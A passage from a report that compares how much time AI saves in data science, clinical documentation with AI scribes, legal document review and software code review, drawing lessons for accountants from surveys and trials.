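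According to Guess's *Survey Shows Data Scientists Spend Most of Their Time Cleaning Data*, Forbes nevertheless reported that data scientists spend 60 per cent of their time cleaning data and about 80 per cent preparing it in total. CrowdFlower had surveyed about 80 people, so the 79 per cent represents roughly 63 people. The CrowdFlower report also quoted the New York Times figure of "up to 80%", which made two weak sources seem to confirm each other.

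*Do data scientists spend 80% of their time cleaning data?* (2020), a blog post, traced the 80% claim from an IBM marketing page to a Harvard Business Review article, then to an IBM blog, and finally to CrowdFlower. The post also reports a 2018 survey by Kaggle, a data science competition site, which did ask about time. Respondents said gathering data took about 11 per cent of a typical project and cleaning it took 15 per cent.

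Later surveys that asked about time also found much less than 80 per cent. Anaconda, which distributes data science software, ran two of them. *Data Prep Still Dominates Data Scientists’ Time, Survey Finds* describes the 2020 edition, and Anaconda's *2022 State of Data Science* (2022) had 3,493 respondents. ITPro reports a 2025 survey of data analysts that asked for answers in hours.

| Survey | Time spent on data preparation |
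|---|---|
| Kaggle, 2018 | 26% of a typical project |
| Anaconda, 2020 | About 45% |
| Anaconda, 2022 | 38% |
| Data analysts, 2025 | 10.6 hours, against 11.2 on analysis |

If the analysts worked a 40-hour week, 10.6 hours is 26 per cent of it. The surveys define data work differently, with Anaconda's 2020 figure including data loading, and all of them rely on people's own estimates. Their figures range from a quarter to just under a half. Planning teams report 40 to 55 per cent, so data scientists seem to spend no more of their time on data work than planners, and perhaps less.

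### Why cleaning data takes judgement

A bank statement has the same columns every month, but Wickham writes that "every messy dataset is messy in its own way". A small set of tools can still fix most of the common layout problems. The harder decisions depend on what the analyst wants to know. A customer's home and work phone numbers can sit in two columns for most purposes, but an analyst looking for fraud might want them in one column, because a number that several people share could be a warning sign.

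Data-cleaning errors can also go unnoticed. CHANCE's *The Importance of Data Cleaning* gives the example of missing values coded as 99. If 95 customers have an average age of 40 and five missing ages are coded as 99, the calculated average is about 43. That looks plausible, and no failed balance check reveals the error.

AI saves time when people only have to get data out of documents. In *AI-assisted Protocol Information Extraction For Improved Accuracy and Efficiency* (2026), 13 clinical research coordinators extracted details such as visit schedules from protocols, which set out how a trial will run. Each coordinator filled in one spreadsheet from scratch and checked another that AI had already filled in. The median time fell from 150 minutes to 90 with AI, a 40 per cent saving. The mean fell by 47 minutes, or 28 per cent, because some AI-filled sheets took far longer than the typical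 one. Checking these sheets resembles checking a proposed ledger entry against an invoice, since the coordinators had the protocol in front of them.

A data analysis usually has no outside record, such as a bank statement, to check against. *Many AI Analysts, One Dataset* (2026) fixed the hypothesis and the quantity to estimate, then ran AI analysts about 5,000 times on three datasets to study how much their methods varied. Competent people also clean and model the same data differently.

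People will probably keep the work of choosing the question, judging whether an analysis is sound and deciding what to do about it, as *From More to Better* (2026) expects. The paper raises the same worry about juniors as accounting firms do, citing a study by Shen and Tamkin in which developers who learned an unfamiliar programming library with AI help did worse at understanding concepts, reading code and fixing faults. It suggests regular meetings where people review AI-generated analyses together.

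### Doctors and their notes

Doctors have to document every visit. An AI scribe records the conversation and drafts the note, which the doctor edits. Hospital record systems log how long documentation takes, which is better evidence than estimates.

*Use of an AI Scribe and Electronic Health Record Efficiency* compared scribe users with similar clinicians who had no scribe. Per appointment, users spent 1.8 minutes (15.9 per cent) less on notes and 2.4 minutes (8.5 per cent) less in the record system overall. These figures imply that an appointment needs about 28 minutes of work in the system, of which notes take about 11. The other 17 minutes presumably go on tasks that a note-drafting scribe does not do, such as reading test results and ordering treatment.

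The largest study, by Rotenstein and colleagues, covered 8,581 clinicians at five US academic institutions, about a fifth of whom adopted an AI scribe. According to HealthDay's *AI scribe use modestly reduces clinical documentation time* (2026), adopters saved 16 minutes of documentation per eight scheduled clinic hours relative to the others. AusDoc's *AI scribes cut time spent note-taking by 10%, JAMA study suggests* puts the saving at about 10 per cent, so documentation had been taking roughly 160 minutes, or a third of the scheduled day. Doctors write some notes in the evening, so documentation takes up a smaller share of their total working time.

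Sixteen minutes is only 3.3 per cent of eight hours, and adopters saw just 0.49 more patients a week. Mass General Brigham's *AI scribes linked to modest reductions in EHR documentation time* reports that clinicians who used the scribe in more than half of their visits saved three times as much documentation time, but that only 32 per cent used it that often. Those clinicians chose to use it heavily, so it might save the others less time even if they used it as often.

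*Ambient AI Scribes in Clinical Practice* (2025) reports a randomised trial of AI scribes with 238 physicians in three groups. Physicians given Nabla spent 9.5 per cent less time writing notes than the control group, while those given Microsoft's DAX Copilot showed no significant change. UCLA Health's *UCLA study finds AI scribes may reduce documentation time* reports that time per note fell by 41 seconds, from 4 minutes 30 seconds, in the Nabla group and by 18 seconds in the control group, a net saving of 23 seconds. Physicians used Nabla in only 29.5 per cent of visits, so if the whole effect came from those visits, it saved about 78 seconds in each.

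A smaller trial at the University of Wisconsin, with 66 practitioners, found a bigger effect. Everyone eventually got the scribe, at randomly assigned times. It saved about 22 minutes of documentation a day, which UW Health's *New research shows ambient AI measurably improves health care practitioner well-being* rounds up to 30. Afshar and Baumann (2026), in *A Pragmatic Randomized Controlled Trial of Ambient Artificial Intelligence*, say that the software company provided no funding. In both trials practitioners also reported less exhaustion, which may matter more to a hospital than the time saved.

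The most impressive result came from simulated consultations in *Evaluating the impact of artificial intelligence scribes on clinical documentation*, where documentation took 36.3 per cent of the visit by hand and 11.2 per cent with an AI scribe. But the visits were not significantly shorter overall, partly because clinicians had to review and edit the drafts.

Doctors still examine the patient, make the diagnosis and take responsibility for the note. *Implementing Artificial Intelligence in Daily Clinical Practice* warns that an AI scribe can omit or invent details, or attribute them to the wrong person. Physicians in the 238-person trial reported clinically significant inaccuracies "occasionally". MDLinx's *AI scribes hit the ‘modest savings’ chapter* (2026) describes a separate study in which humans still wrote better notes than AI scribes.

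### Lawyers and documents

Junior lawyers do two kinds of work that resemble data validation. In document review they search a large set of files for anything relevant to a case, and in contract review they look for missing or risky clauses. The trials of AI in law measure how fast and how well people, usually law students, do such tasks, but not how much of a lawyer's week the tasks take up. These trials therefore can't confirm the common belief that junior lawyers spend most of their time reading documents, though it may well be true.

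*Lawyering in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (Choi, Monahan and Schwarcz, 2024) reports the first randomised trial of AI help with legal analysis. Students who had GPT-4 worked much faster, but their work improved only slightly and inconsistently. *AI-Powered Lawyering* describes a similar trial on six legal tasks with two newer tools: OpenAI's o1-preview, which reasons step by step before answering, and Vincent AI, which bases its answers on legal sources it looks up. Both tools significantly improved quality and kept the gain in speed. They are old by now, so current models probably help more.

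The form of the software's help also matters. In *Building a Better Lawyer*, people read legal complaints, which are the documents that open a lawsuit. AI highlighting of important passages cut the time they took by 30 per cent with no measured loss of quality. AI summaries made no difference, and the two together saved less time than highlighting alone. This is probably because a careful reader has to compare a summary with the complaint, but can use highlighting to go straight to the original words. A careful auditor also has to compare an AI summary of board minutes with the minutes themselves.

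For now, lawyers still decide what a document means for the client and are responsible for anything they file. In the American Arbitration Association's *Can AI Make Lawyers Better?*, Schwarcz says that many firms are reluctant to adopt AI despite the gains. The risks include invented sources and confidentiality problems, but Schwarcz worried most that lawyers' reasoning would decline.

### Programmers and code review

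AI has become part of ordinary work in software more than in any other profession, and unusually detailed records show what happened. Programmers save their work in small bundles called commits, then submit a pull request, a proposed change that colleagues can review before it joins the shared program. Eventually the team packages a release for users.

Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026), in *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, followed more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, the main site for sharing code, and compared each one with a similarly active developer from a year earlier. Developers who had adopted every generation of AI tool, up to agents that work unattended, wrote 17.3 times as many lines of code. The gains shrank at each later stage:

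| Output | Multiple after adopting AI tools |
|---|---|
| Lines of code | 17.3 |
| Commits | 2.8 |
| Pull requests | 2.5 |
| Projects worked on | 1.5 |
| Releases | 1.3 |

Demirer and colleagues attribute this to the human work between stages. They estimate an elasticity of substitution of 0.25 between what one stage produces and the human effort that follows, which means that extra code can hardly make up for a shortage of review. In a simplified version with one stage of each kind and equal weights, producing A times as much code multiplies final output by

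((A^−3 + 1) ÷ 2)^(−1/3).

Output rises by 24 per cent with 2.8 times as much code and by 26 per cent with unlimited code, a ceiling like the one the bottleneck formula gives for an accountant. People may not use the extra releases. New apps became more common in three of the four marketplaces studied, but total use of new apps in their first three months did not rise in any of them.

The other main study, *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026), covers 802 developers at a software firm whose technology chief had ordered a doubling of pull requests per engineer. The monthly average rose from 21.2 to 44.3 pull requests per active developer, but He and colleagues attribute only about a 1.5-fold increase to each developer's own use of AI. The rest of the increase came for all developers at once, so the researchers can't tell whether AI caused it.

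The number of pull requests tripled while the number of people reviewing them grew much more slowly, so each reviewer's load doubled. The share of pull requests that any person reviewed fell from 89 to 68 per cent, and the share with a written comment from a person fell from 39 to 21 per cent. Because of the higher volume, the absolute number of pull requests in both groups still rose.

| For every 100 pull requests in early 2025 | Early 2025 | April 2026 |
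|---|---|---|
| Pull requests | 100 | 310 |
| A person reviewed and commented | 39 | 65 |
| No person reviewed | 11 | 99 |

People commented on more code than before, but the amount that no person looked at grew ninefold. AI reviewers checked code that people did not, and covered about 84 per cent of pull requests by the end. *On Autopilot?* (2026) found that in open-source projects, 79 per cent of the accepted pull requests that people had written with AI got no outside review or comment.

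The share of changes the company had to reverse did not rise afterwards. He and colleagues took this as evidence against a sudden drop in quality, but noted that many defects never lead to a reversal. Programmers still decided what to build and, increasingly, which changes a person needed to read.

In software, experience has a less consistent effect than it did among accountants. Utrecht University's *Productivity of AI use in software coding not equal among users* reports that an earlier study found a productivity gain of 3.6 per cent by the end of 2024, all of it among experienced programmers. At the firm He and colleagues studied, which had stronger tools, engineers at every level had similar gains.

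### Which of accounting's lessons carry over

The professions differ in three ways that affect how much time AI can save and how risky it is to rely on. The entries below are rough judgements about typical work.

| Work | Can someone check an answer cheaply? | What can an undetected error cost? | Are the records digital and in standard form? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keeping a ledger | Often, against the bank or a supplier | Usually little, but sometimes a fine or a hidden theft | Bank lines are, contracts are not |
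| Data science | Seldom | As much as the decision that relies on it | Digital, but in many layouts |
| Medical notes | Only by someone who was there | Harm to a patient | The old notes are digital, the conversation is not |
| Legal documents | A citation, yes; a missed clause, no | A lost case or a bad contract | Digital text without a standard form |
| Software | Partly, by running tests | Often a quick reversal, sometimes a security hole | Yes, with a full history of changes |

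Accounting differs most from the other fields in how easily its work can be checked. The bank keeps its own record of the wholesaler's payments, so software can test thousands of entries against a source that the company doesn't control. Doctors and lawyers seldom have such a source. A doctor can compare a draft note with memory, but a missing allergy is easier to overlook than a wrong one, and a lawyer may have to reread the contract to find out whether the AI missed a clause. So even if controls catch most ledger errors, that is little evidence of how safe it is to hand medical and legal tasks to AI. Software is closer to accounting because automatic tests can run on every change, but like the rule that debits equal credits, they catch only the errors that someone thought to test for.

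Whether delegation saves time depends partly on how serious errors are, so accountants should be careful about applying findings from software to their own work. If a change breaks a program, users often notice and a programmer can undo it. A forklift engine wrongly recorded as a repair may go unnoticed until after the tax return is filed. The flat rate of reversals at the firm He and colleagues studied should therefore give little reassurance to a finance director whose staff have started approving entries without reading them.

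Orderly records seem to help everywhere. AI raised developers' output by 44 per cent in codebases that the firm had created since 2022, but by only 12 per cent in older ones, a gain too uncertain to distinguish from zero. The newer codebases also used more modern technology, so age may not be the cause. *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (2025), a trial by the evaluation group METR, found that developers on mature projects were about a fifth slower with the AI tools of the time. Planning teams with good data also reported spending much less time on it than teams with poor data. An employer with messy records should expect smaller gains from AI than the published averages, whatever the profession.

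A job's share of routine work is a poor guide to how much time AI saves. Doctors spent the equivalent of a third of their scheduled day on notes, and the scribes saved about a tenth of that time. The heaviest AI users in Choi and Xie's accounting survey freed 8.5 per cent of their week from data entry alone, two to three times as much as the scribe users saved. Bookkeeping software can post the entry it proposes, but a scribe only drafts part of a longer job that the doctor still has to finish.

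The same differences appear within one accountant's monthly work. Matching bank lines is easy to check and follows a standard form, unlike reading a 40-page warehouse lease to find out which payments the company owes. A missed clause in the lease could leave the accounts wrong for years. For lease reading, a finance director would learn more from the legal trials than from a study of transaction coding.
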